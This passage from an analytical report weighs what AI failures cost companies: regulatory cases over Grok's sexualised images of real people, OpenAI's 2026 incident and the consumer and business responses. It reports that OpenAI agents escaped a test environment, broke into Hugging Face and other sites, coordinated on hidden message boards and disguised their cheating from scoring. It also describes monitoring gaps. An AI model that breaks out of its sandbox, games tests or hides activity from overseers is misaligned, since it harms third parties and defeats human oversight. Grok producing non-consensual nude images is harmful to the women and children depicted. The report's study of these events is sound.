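Four authorities opened prominent investigations within about three weeks. None had published a final decision or imposed a fine over the images by early December 2026.

Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened its case on 12 January. On 3 February it decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of technology regulation. The duties at issue in the Online Safety Act apply to services on which users share content with one another, so they cover X but not xAI, which built the model. Ofcom then tested X and Grok with its own accounts and devices in February and March.

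In October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator had discovered that accounts without age checks could open pornography under certain conditions. X fixed this immediately, and Ofcom set aside that part of the case without making findings. Regulators can evidently get changes from X without a fine, but Ofcom says this fault had no direct connection with the reports about Grok. Ofcom must issue a provisional notice and let X respond before it can fine the company, and it had not issued one by its October update. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of the relevant worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

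California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on 14 January and sent xAI a cease and desist letter two days later, demanding that it immediately stop creating and distributing the images (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). In February Bonta said that xAI had deflected responsibility and still allowed some sexualised content for paying subscribers (The Standard, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*). He added that stopping would not excuse what the company had already done. Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*, describes their cases as the first by US states over the issue.

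The European Commission opened its case against X over Grok on 26 January, and Vergnolle was still waiting for the outcome on 3 December. The EU did fine X €120 million in late 2025, but over other matters, such as the blue check marks that X sells, which regulators found deceptive. X is challenging that fine in court with the support of the US government, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026). The fine followed a two-year investigation. If the Grok case takes as long, the decision will come in early 2028, so the lack of a fine so far is little indication of whether X broke the law.

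The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (2026), announced its investigations on 3 February. They cover xAI as well as X because they concern whether the companies handled personal data lawfully, and a photograph of a real person is personal data whether or not users share it. The law firm Macfarlanes, in *X marks the spot*, considers this arguably a more straightforward route than Ofcom's. The ICO has published no outcome. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) opened a similar inquiry into X two weeks later on behalf of people in the EU.

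The countries that blocked Grok needed only days, because a block requires a much simpler judgement than a fine. A ministry can order a block based on what anyone can see on the site, and lift it later. A regulator that wants a fine to survive in court has to prove what the company knew and did. By then, the developer may have released several more models.

### What xAI raised meanwhile

On 6 January, when the images were already spreading, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, $5 billion more than its target. Press reports put its value at about $230 billion. Ten days later, Tesla agreed to buy around $2 billion of shares in the same round. SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February at a valuation of $250 billion.

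Investors may not have cared about the scandal, but these deals are weak evidence of that. Most of those in the January round had probably decided to invest before it began. Musk runs both Tesla and SpaceX, so neither was a sceptical outsider. The money does show that xAI could afford better safeguards throughout the scandal.

The states would have to prove thousands of violations for the penalties to matter next to such sums. Virginia can ask for at most $2,500 for each wilful violation and Oregon for $25,000. To win $200 million, which is 1% of what xAI raised in January, Oregon would have to prove 8,000 violations and Virginia 80,000. That is possible, because Oregon wants the court to count each misleading statement, omission or unfair tactic separately. Both states also want the companies to hand over their gains from any violations. A court order to change how Grok works could cost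 more than the penalties, depending on its wording.

Civil claims add to the cost. *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC* (2026), a proposed class action, was filed on 23 January on behalf of women and girls whom Grok had undressed in images. xAI asked the judge to pause the case during related criminal proceedings and to move it to Texas, KQED reported. The judge refused both requests, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. The City of Baltimore (2026) filed a complaint in March under its consumer protection ordinance. In an October securities filing, SpaceX warned shareholders that Virginia was considering legal action.

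### The company's defence

xAI now goes by the name SpaceX Super Intelligence. It says that sexual images of children and explicit images of real people without their consent have no place in Grok. In its account, "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and the company acted promptly to tighten its protections. It closes accounts and notifies the police, and in July it sued a man in the United States whom it accused of using Grok to make child abuse material.

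The users chose the victims and typed the requests, and many of them probably committed crimes. But Reuters' reporters did not need to trick Grok, which often made the pictures even after they told it that the people in the photos had not consented. The company's policy also relied on the software to make a difficult judgement. On 14 January Musk wrote that Grok's adult setting should allow topless images of imaginary adults but not of real ones. Photo editing usually starts with a picture of a real person, so a tool that permits nudity in general has to recognise every case where it is forbidden.

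Virginia goes further and alleges that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature", meant to push a lagging product to tens of millions of new users. The class action similarly alleges that xAI knew the danger to women and girls and chose to profit from demand for the images, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). Vergnolle cites a Le Monde report that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. No court has ruled on these allegations. If they were true, the usual calculation about delay would no longer apply, because the company would have expected the incident to make money.

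xAI has set out its legal case most fully in London, where Jess Asato, a Labour member of parliament who had criticised Musk and Grok, is suing over sexualised images of herself. The company says that it removed the images that broke its rules, including a video of a sexual assault in preparation. The rest, it argues, were so obviously artificial and implausible that they could not breach her privacy. It also says that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts".

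Asato replies that the company rewrote users' requests, added graphic details and published the results from an account it controls. If she is right about the rewriting, the argument about prompts is much weaker, because the company's own system wrote part of the instructions. The argument about implausible images would, oddly, give the company more protection from a privacy claim when a humiliating picture is more outlandish, even though the victim may suffer just as much.

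In the United States, the company has also invoked free speech in a lawsuit to overturn a Minnesota law against nude deepfakes. In its complaint, quoted by News From The States, it accepts that a state may ban the "dissemination" of such images without consent but argues that Minnesota's law "extends far beyond that goal". A ban on sharing mainly affects users, but a ban that also covers making the images can apply to the company whose model made them.

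Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, answers that xAI can't sue on behalf of its users and has no relevant free speech interest of its own, according to MLex's *xAI can't sue Minnesota over nude deepfake ban on behalf of users* (2026). He also argues that such a challenge succeeds only if a substantial number of the law's applications are unconstitutional. xAI may be right that the ban is worded too broadly, even if its purpose is sound. But winning on that point would not excuse the images Grok made of people who had objected.

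### Which patterns hold up

Foreseeable misuse, a release before the safeguards were ready and a first fix that fell short sum up the Grok image scandal very well, but the other controversies only in part.

In nearly every case somebody had already seen signs of trouble. Bing's trial users had, and so had the GPT-4o testers and anyone who remembered Grok's behaviour in May. Hindsight makes these warnings look stronger than they were. A large developer probably hears doubts before every launch, and a list of scandals includes only the launches that went badly. To judge how much a tester's unease should count, outsiders would need to know how often testers felt uneasy before releases that turned out fine, which is information the companies have but don't publish.

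Misuse explains fewer of the cases. The Tay and Grok image incidents depended on users who wanted the bad result, but Gemini, GPT-4o and often Bing's chatbot failed during ordinary use, when a filter against bad actors would not have helped.

Gemini also doesn't fit the idea that developers release products before adding safeguards, because Google had added one and it caused the failure. A developer that learned from Tay only to restrict its models more would risk a failure like Gemini's. But Gemini does fit a broader pattern, in which developers release products before fully testing them, including their safeguards. Google evidently hadn't tried its safeguard on enough ordinary historical requests, and OpenAI had no test for flattery.

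The consequences for the companies were not proportional to the harm. Google's overcautious generator offended many people and misrepresented history, and Google went without the feature for six months. Grok produced millions of sexualised pictures of real women and children, but xAI kept the feature running in most of the world, with restrictions.

Most of the first fixes were complete. Microsoft took Tay offline, Google paused the generation of all pictures of people, and OpenAI restored the old model. Bing's limit on conversation length was a partial fix, but it dealt with most of the problem. By contrast, the paywall on Grok's image features left the dangerous function available to anyone who paid.

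A likely reason is that the Grok images harmed someone other than the user. A chatbot that threatens its users or draws historically inaccurate soldiers is a worse product for them, so the developer wants to fix it even without outside pressure. A man who asked Grok to undress a colleague got what he wanted while she bore the harm, so nearly all of the cost was external. GPT-4o falls in between, because many users enjoyed the flattery. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people protested that the company brought the old model back for paying users within days.

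Six cases can't prove this, and incentives aren't the whole explanation. OpenAI and Google could presumably have attracted some of the same customers, yet their chatbots declined the requests Reuters tried. xAI's small safety team and Musk's wish for a less restricted chatbot probably also mattered.

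## What did the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face cost OpenAI?

In July 2026, OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face was an uninvolved third party, like the people in Grok's images, but OpenAI reacted far more strongly than xAI had. It shut down the model most responsible, paused some of its training for two weeks and devoted millions of dollars' worth of computing to an investigation. One likely reason is that OpenAI was also a victim and needed to fix the problem for its own sake. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI's agents got into part of the company's own cloud infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets.

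The computing for the investigation probably cost less than OpenAI earns in a day. The delays to its research and its next model probably cost more, but outsiders can only estimate how much.

### Eight weeks of missed signs

The dates below come mostly from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Nothing that stopped the behaviour |
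| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert led responders to agents with administrator-level control of a shared service | Took the service offline and closed the routes it knew about |
| 7 July | | Resumed the hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's main systems | Didn't notice |
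| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by an unknown AI agent | Asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A third alert | Began a wider investigation |
| 20 July | Evidence pointed to OpenAI's own models | Told Hugging Face and stopped the tests |
| 21 July | | Told the public |

OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were behind the attack, a week after it ended and nearly eight weeks after the first sighting. Two groups of staff had come across the agents' messages to one another by the end of June, but the leaders who handled the alert of 5 July didn't know about the message board. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day of the discovery and the public a day later.

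### Was haste to blame?

OpenAI's decision to restart the tests on 7 July looks like its hastiest. Two days earlier, it had discovered that agents controlled a service in its research network. It repaired the flaws it knew about and reported one to the software's maker, but it did not yet understand what the agents had been doing. The agents were back on the internet the day after the tests resumed. Their new way out relied on a flaw that nobody knew about, so a longer pause would have helped only if OpenAI had used it to study their behaviour.

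A launch deadline can't explain most of this, though, because the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI says it never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, did come out in July, so some of the testing may have been urgent. Competition could still have had an indirect effect, since a lab learns from its prototypes and wants the results soon.

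OpenAI would have lost little by stopping the test on 27 June. The responders knew that the alert came from a hacking test, which may have reassured them, since hacking tests can be expected to set off security alarms. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who can stop a run, so uncertainty about who had that authority probably played a part too.

The team that saw the agents' behaviour in late May could have passed it on in minutes, so haste is a poor explanation for why it didn't. Perhaps the behaviour didn't seem unusual enough to report. OpenAI describes models cheating on their tasks as a constant problem in training, and people who see odd shortcuts every week may stop reporting them.

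The most damaging lapse may have been the lack of monitoring. OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags dangerous behaviour, but did not run it on these tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the version it uses now would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate with hindsight, after studying the attack. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, considers constant monitoring of agents' logs basic, as Forlini reported in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026).

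OpenAI says the gap in monitoring arose because it had concentrated on work it considered riskier, such as training its strongest models. That was mainly a misjudgement of risk. But monitoring uses computing power that could go to research, so a company racing its competitors has a reason to limit it.

Other causes had little to do with speed. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do without them, and a slower company might have done the same.

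### The bill for the investigation

By early August, OpenAI had used 3 million GPU hours on the investigation (a GPU hour is one AI chip running for an hour). It had used AI models to search more than 7 billion log entries. Three infrastructure experts told Fortune that the GPU hours were worth between $4 million and $15 million, depending on the type of chip, and Forlini considered about $7 million a safe estimate.

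OpenAI may not have paid anything extra, because it could have taken the chips from its existing research budget, but it couldn't use them for anything else at the same time. If it would otherwise have sold the computing to customers at a 70% margin, the margin The Information reported for OpenAI in December 2025, $7 million of computing would have meant about $23 million in lost sales. If it would have used the chips for research, it lost the results of those experiments, which are much harder to price.

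The GPU hours also understate the total cost. They leave out another three weeks of investigation, the outside advisers OpenAI hired, including the security company CrowdStrike, and the staff it moved from other work to security.

OpenAI is privately held and doesn't have to publish quarterly accounts, so the cost can be compared only roughly with its revenue. If OpenAI earned only a tenth of Anthropic's $5.7 billion a month, or $570 million, it would take in $7 million in about nine hours and $15 million in about nineteen. OpenAI almost certainly earned more than that, so even at the highest estimate, the investigation's computing cost less than a day's revenue. Reallocating the chips could hurt a research team without visibly affecting the company's accounts.

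The new monitoring may cost much more. It adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the monitored models, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). At that rate, $7 million would cover monitoring for $35 million worth of computing. Monitoring the July tests would therefore have cost less than investigating them afterwards, unless they used more computing than that. However, OpenAI could not have known in advance which tests would go wrong, so a fair comparison would include every test it would have had to monitor.

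The break-in also harmed Hugging Face. Agents ran code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories, and its staff had to reconstruct about 17,600 actions to find out what had happened. They first tried using Anthropic's models, but the models' safety rules blocked much of the work. The team then switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's account of the attack and gave the company access to its restricted security programme. That help may have reduced the burden on Hugging Face, but the company still had to contain an attack it had done nothing to cause.

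### Slower research and a late Astra

OpenAI's research slowed for more than a month. Immediately after the discovery, the company halted many research runs in which its strongest models could execute code or reach the internet, and checked each type of work before letting it resume. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the prototype. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, on the latest models it meant to release. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any of its AI development over safety concerns.

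The largest planned training run restarted on 28 August, more than five weeks after the discovery. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not quantify them. It had some reason to emphasise these losses, since it was telling the public that it could pace itself. The pause also weakened OpenAI's competitive position. Anthropic said that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Customers or researchers who believed this had less reason to expect delays at Anthropic.

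Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model, had no part in the break-in. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra. It promised more testing before any release and slower development until the right safeguards were in place, as its Preparedness Framework required (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited group of organisations on 3 September and promised it to paying ChatGPT users within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

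The first release came 27 days after the announcement. OpenAI had not published a planned release date, so the delay itself may have been shorter or longer. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) says only that the company delayed parts of the model's development and release over "several weeks".

The break-in caused only part of that delay. OpenAI gave Astra's hacking ability as a separate reason for slowing down, and it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Under its framework, Astra would have needed stronger safeguards even if the July tests had gone well. But the two-week training pause followed the break-in, and OpenAI says the pause affected some of Astra's training, so I think two weeks is a reasonable guess for the break-in's share of the delay. That could be too high if OpenAI would have done the same security work for Astra anyway,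 or too low if the break-in made the company stricter in August.

The earlier assumption that a month's delay loses 5% of a month's revenue gives a rough estimate of the cost. A two-week delay would cost a company earning $570 million a month about $13 million, nearly twice the investigation's likely computing bill. It would cost a company earning as much as Anthropic about $130 million. OpenAI's revenue is probably closer to Anthropic's, but some customers will have bought Astra two weeks later, which would reduce the loss.

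These sums exclude the postponed share sale, the inquiries by Congress and the states, and anything OpenAI gained. Its engineers found weaknesses in its research network that outside attackers might otherwise have used to steal from it, and preventing one such theft could save more than the whole investigation cost.

### How open was OpenAI?

OpenAI disclosed its role quickly but took five weeks to explain it. On 24 July, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, asked for far more detail so that others could learn from the case. John Schulman, a co-founder who had left OpenAI, wanted a detailed transcript (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). By the end of the month, Hugging Face had published a 23-page account, while OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its original post.

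OpenAI did much better in August. Two of its staff described the agents' behaviour at a security conference, and many people praised their candour. The 37-page technical report followed three weeks later. OpenAI also gave about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions, including their raw reasoning, to two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. METR called this "an excellent precedent". Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* pointed out that no law had required OpenAI to publish so much detail.

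The outside review was useful because it corrected the public account of the motive. OpenAI (2026) had written in its July post that the models broke into Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions. METR and Redwood found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn how the test was scored, so that they could disguise their cheating. Developers who relied on the July version might have tried to prevent a repeat by hiding the answers better, which would not have removed this motive.

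But the three researchers who did the review had six days, and OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. They did not investigate the following week, when agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's report for what the agents did with that access, and Platformer found its account of that week minimal.

OpenAI also influenced how the reviewers presented their findings. It asked for redactions and commented on the draft, and METR (2026) responded to the comments by making corrections and changing the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. METR did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and did not check the claims in it. Some redactions are easy to defend, because a complete description of the attack could help someone repeat it, and comments on a draft can remove real mistakes. But when a company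 chooses the dates, supplies the records and comments on the draft, readers can't tell whether a given change made the account more accurate or just more flattering.

METR now argues that outside investigators need broad access, including the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). Transcripts show what the agents did on one occasion, but investigators could rerun the models under different instructions to find out which conditions caused the behaviour.

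OpenAI's own technical report also had gaps. It included no code and did not give the prompt researchers had used to start the agents, as Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The missing prompt matters more than the missing code, because without it nobody outside can judge how far the instructions encouraged the agents to hack whatever they found. Forlini also noted that the report left out the agents' more chilling messages, but OpenAI quoted several in a summary published the same day. OpenAI wrote in the summary that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report only that they "could have". The difference may be accidental, but "should" comes closer to admitting fault.

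A more serious complaint is that OpenAI didn't mention another incident at all. On 4 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had taken over a German website in the spring and used it as a message board. OpenAI officials had learned of this weeks earlier and "kept it under wraps", according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Two outside researchers had found more than 15,000 edits on the site by searching the web, without access to OpenAI's systems. TNW's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* calls their attribution circumstantial, since it rests largely on account names and traffic from a cloud service that OpenAI uses. Reuters also had two sources familiar with the matter, which makes the link much more credible.

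Nolan (2026) soon described more cases in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*. Agents had made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a schoolteacher. They had also used other people's access keys to get public crime statistics from an FBI site. The researchers stressed that nobody had hacked a private database.

OpenAI could say that none of this contradicted its earlier statements. In July it had acknowledged a small number of other cases in which models used exposed passwords or keys, and said it knew of nothing as severe as the Hugging Face attack. Edits to a wiki are far less serious. But in the German case, agents were coordinating on a public website about two months before the attack, which is the kind of early sign that Toner and Schulman had wanted to learn from.

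The two cases also differ in how much OpenAI could have hidden. Hugging Face had already announced the July intrusion, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their records. They might well have identified OpenAI without its help, so the company gave up little by coming forward. The public did not yet know about the German incident, and by late August OpenAI faced a subpoena from Alabama, so it had much more to gain from staying quiet.

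## Do users and business customers leave after a failure?

Lost customers could cost a developer far more than an investigation does. By August 2026 OpenAI's annualised revenue was more than $40 billion, according to the Financial Times story *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users*. Losing 1% of that would cost over $400 million a year, while the computing for the Hugging Face investigation was worth $15 million at most. But the same story reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had grown by 35% since the start of July, the month of the break-in, so new business more than made up for any customers who left because of it.

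### What people tell pollsters

Americans are wary of AI but use it more and more. In February 2026, 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it was too slow, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports from the same survey that roughly one in four used a chatbot every day. In May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% thought AI was moving too fast, but this isn't necessarily a rise, because the two pollsters asked different questions.

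Polls that repeat the same questions give a better idea of change. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that views of AI had become more negative over the past year while use had increased. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of adults who never use AI in everyday life fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November, when it polled 1,090 people.

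People can think AI is bad for society and still want its help with their emails. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Only 35–37% of each major assistant's users said they trusted AI in general. A poll showing that an incident had lowered trust in AI would therefore be weak evidence that anyone had stopped using it.

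Questions about named companies are more useful. Axios and the pollster Harris began the 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly reputation ranking, by asking 6,226 Americans in December 2025 which companies came to mind (Axios, 2026). OpenAI ranked 68th in 2024 (Axios, *X vs. Nvidia*, 2024) and again in 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026). Anthropic first entered the ranking in 2026, at 15th.

OpenAI's rank did not change, but the partisan gap in its scores widened. Republicans scored it 1 point higher than Democrats did in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (Axios, 2026). Bad reputations can also recover. In the Harris Poll's *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings* (2026), the biggest gains went to companies that had earlier faced a public backlash, including Tesla and UnitedHealth. Some of this recovery would probably have happened anyway, since a company usually does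 better the year after its worst one.

### The campaign to quit ChatGPT

The best-documented consumer backlash against an AI company began at the end of February 2026. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract for refusing to allow certain military uses of Claude (Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026)). A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions.

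*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives daily estimates from the app analytics firm Sensor Tower. On Saturday 28 February, US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295% from the day before. Few people delete an app on an ordinary day, so the rise could still involve a small share of users. If one user in a thousand normally does so, the rise would bring it to four in a thousand. The number of Americans using the app fell by 13% that Saturday, but was only 2% lower than in the previous week. Visits to the website on Sunday were down 17% on the previous week, though part of that may have been the usual weekend dip.

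Users stayed angry after the news coverage faded. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) reports that ChatGPT uninstalls peaked in the week of 9–15 March, at about 200% above their average. But Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT only from 1 to 5 March, and ChatGPT's app passed a billion monthly users worldwide in May.

ChatGPT did lose market share, but it had been losing it for a long time. Its share of the US mobile market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in January 2026, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, or about two percentage points a month. By April it was 38.1%, according to Gen AI Chatbots (2026), by the app analytics firm Apptopia. It would have been about 39% if it had kept falling by two points a month, or about 41% if it had kept falling by the same proportion each month. By this rough method, the boycott reduced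 ChatGPT's share by between one and three points.

Claude's share rose far more, from 1.5% to 13.1%, but the boycott can't explain all of that either. Claude had already climbed from 124th in Apple's US download ranking in late January to the twenties by 22 February, before OpenAI signed its deal. Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements had raised its daily users by 11%, according to EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share*.

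OpenAI had also annoyed some of its most loyal users in mid-February by retiring GPT-4o, the model whose flattering update it had withdrawn the year before. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) studies the "Keep4o" movement, which opposed the retirement. Some users who left ChatGPT in March may have been angrier about losing the model than about the Pentagon. Customers may punish a developer for removing a product they like, even one that critics consider harmful.

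Most paying customers stayed. YipitData, which tracks purchases through emailed receipts, followed Americans who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of December 2025. Six months later, 80.4% of those who had paid only for ChatGPT were still subscribers, compared with 72.5% of those who had also paid for Claude. MediaPost's *QuitGPT Is a Real Protest* cites the advertising scholar Lucy Atkinson's view that boycotts work best when people have an alternative, which fits this difference. But people with two subscriptions may also have dropped one to save $20 a month. Without a figure for an ordinary six months, nobody can tell how many cancellations were due to the boycott.

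The boycott of OpenAI over its Pentagon deal was small next to ChatGPT's user base. OECD's *Public Boycott of OpenAI After Pentagon AI Deal* (2026), an AI-written entry in the organisation's incident monitor, reports that over 1.5 million people were mobilised. If all of them had been weekly users and quit for good, OpenAI would have lost less than 0.2% of its users.

The boycott was also more a protest against OpenAI's politics than against a failure of its product. An appeal quoted in *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting Chat GPT* cites the Pentagon contract, the use of ChatGPT in immigration enforcement, and OpenAI's funding of a campaign group that attacks supporters of AI regulation. The boycott is therefore good evidence that some users will switch quickly when they are angry and have an alternative, but weak evidence that a safety failure would make them angry. Grok was still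 widely used after its image scandal. In Zou's survey five months later, one in five AI users had used it in the past month.

### Why growth can hide a loss

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to Sam Altman, and OpenAI reported 1.2 billion in September 2026. The boycott and the break-in both happened between those dates. The growth doesn't show whether OpenAI lost users over them, because that depends on how many it would have had otherwise.

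OpenAI's weekly users grew from 800 million to 1.2 billion in eleven months, or about 3.8% a month. If an incident stopped all growth for two weeks, after which it resumed at the old rate, OpenAI would have about 20 million fewer users than it otherwise would, and the published totals would still show a healthy rise. With revenue of $40 billion, OpenAI earns an average of about $33 a year per weekly user, so the missing users would be worth more than $600 million a year. New users are probably worth less than the average, since many pay nothing, but even a tenth of that sum is several times the computing bill for the investigation.

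Outsiders could estimate the missing growth by comparing ChatGPT with a rival that had no incident, but the incident affects the rival too. If 10 million people move from ChatGPT to Gemini, the gap between the two changes by 20 million, so the loss looks twice as large as it is. If the incident puts people off chatbots altogether, both products lose users and the loss looks too small.

Ordinary turnover makes a small effect even harder to find. Apptopia estimates that half of casual AI users stop in any given month and that about a quarter of lapsed users return. Heavy users hardly ever stop. An incident could drive away a few million casual users, and no one outside the company could distinguish them from those who would have left anyway.

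### What moves business customers

The figures for businesses are better. Ramp, which handles corporate cards and invoices, publishes the share of its American business customers that pay each AI developer.

| Month in 2026 | Pay Anthropic | Pay OpenAI | Around that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 24.4% | About 35% | OpenAI's Pentagon deal, at the very end of the month |
| March | 30.6% | 35.2% | Boycott of ChatGPT |
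| April | 34.4% | 32.3% | Claude outages and usage limits |
| July | 43.5% | 39.7% | Hugging Face break-in |
| August | 43.8% | 39.8% | OpenAI's technical report on the break-in |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% | First full month after news of the German website |

The break-in had little visible effect on OpenAI's share. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that OpenAI's share rose by 0.23 points in July, and Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports a rise of 0.09 points in August. Anthropic's share rose by 0.34 points in August, 0.25 points more than OpenAI's. That small difference may have nothing to do with the break-in, because OpenAI's growth had already slowed before it.

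A customer can cut its spending and still be counted in these figures, which record who pays a developer but not how much, as The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* notes. In *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian, estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the money that businesses pay to OpenAI and Anthropic. If a developer lost one in twenty of those businesses, its share in the table would fall by only about 0.05 percentage points, but its business revenue could fall by 4%. Moving work elsewhere is easy, since 52% of the companies that use either developer pay both, according to Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026). The jump in OpenAI's revenue over the summer makes a large hidden loss unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one.

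Anthropic's rise is the best candidate for a case where safety won over business customers. In Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?*, Kharazian observes that OpenAI's coding tool was about as good as Anthropic's and cheaper, yet about 70% of first-time buyers who chose between the two companies chose Anthropic. He thinks price and performance alone can't explain this, and suggests that Claude had become a mark of identity, pointing to the backlash over the Pentagon deal.

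The timing of these changes only partly matches the boycott. Anthropic's share rose by 4.9 points in February and OpenAI's fell by 1.5, then the largest monthly fall Ramp had recorded for any AI company. But OpenAI signed its Pentagon deal in the last days of the month, after businesses had made nearly all of February's purchases. In March, when the boycott peaked, OpenAI's share hardly changed. It fell by 2.9 points in April and then gained more than seven points by July, after OpenAI released a new model and offered its coding tool on generous terms.

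Coding is a simpler explanation. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October. In Zou's survey, Claude was the main assistant for 7% of users but for 33% of coding tasks. Engineers may prefer Claude regardless of benchmarks and prices.

Businesses also ignored an official warning about Anthropic. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* reports that the company's share among businesses rose by a record amount after the Pentagon designated it a security risk. Businesses may have considered the label political, in which case they might still react to a real security failure.

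In Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, Kharazian named high costs, outages and usage limits as threats to Anthropic's lead, but didn't mention safety. Price has since proved important. Ramp called Anthropic's Fable 5 the best model ever to reach the market, but the model made up only 6% of the text that businesses paid Anthropic to process in its first month, apparently because it cost about twice as much as OpenAI's best model. Nolan's (2026) *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* describes a shift to cheap Chinese models, though the shift was still modest in August, when 6.4% of the businesses that paid for AI used platforms offering such models.

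The clearest evidence against safety as a selling point comes from xAI, the company behind Grok. The share of Ramp's businesses paying xAI more than tripled, from under 2% in February, just after the image scandal, to 6.3% in October. Kharazian credits the growth to a good coding product and a popular agent. The scandal might still have kept some buyers away.

### Does a rival gain, or does everyone lose?

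When customers do react to a company's failure, they may switch to a rival. The rival may also suffer from reputational spillover, a loss of trust in a whole industry caused by one company's failure.

Experiments suggest that people readily blame all AI for what one system does. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) had about 720 people read a story about a human or chatbot office assistant. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software as an excuse for falling behind with work. Readers of that version thought worse of the assistant and of other assistants of the same kind, whether human or chatbot. In a second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant had a name and the questions were about humans or AIs in general. The bad behaviour still lowered people's opinion of AIs but no longer affected their opinion of humans.

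Manoli and colleagues also describe earlier work by Longoni and others, in which more than 3,000 people read about mistakes in government welfare programmes. An AI's mistake damaged opinions of other AIs more than an official's mistake damaged opinions of other officials. Poor performance can have the same effect as bad behaviour. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites a study in which people who had used one bad algorithm became less willing to use unrelated ones.

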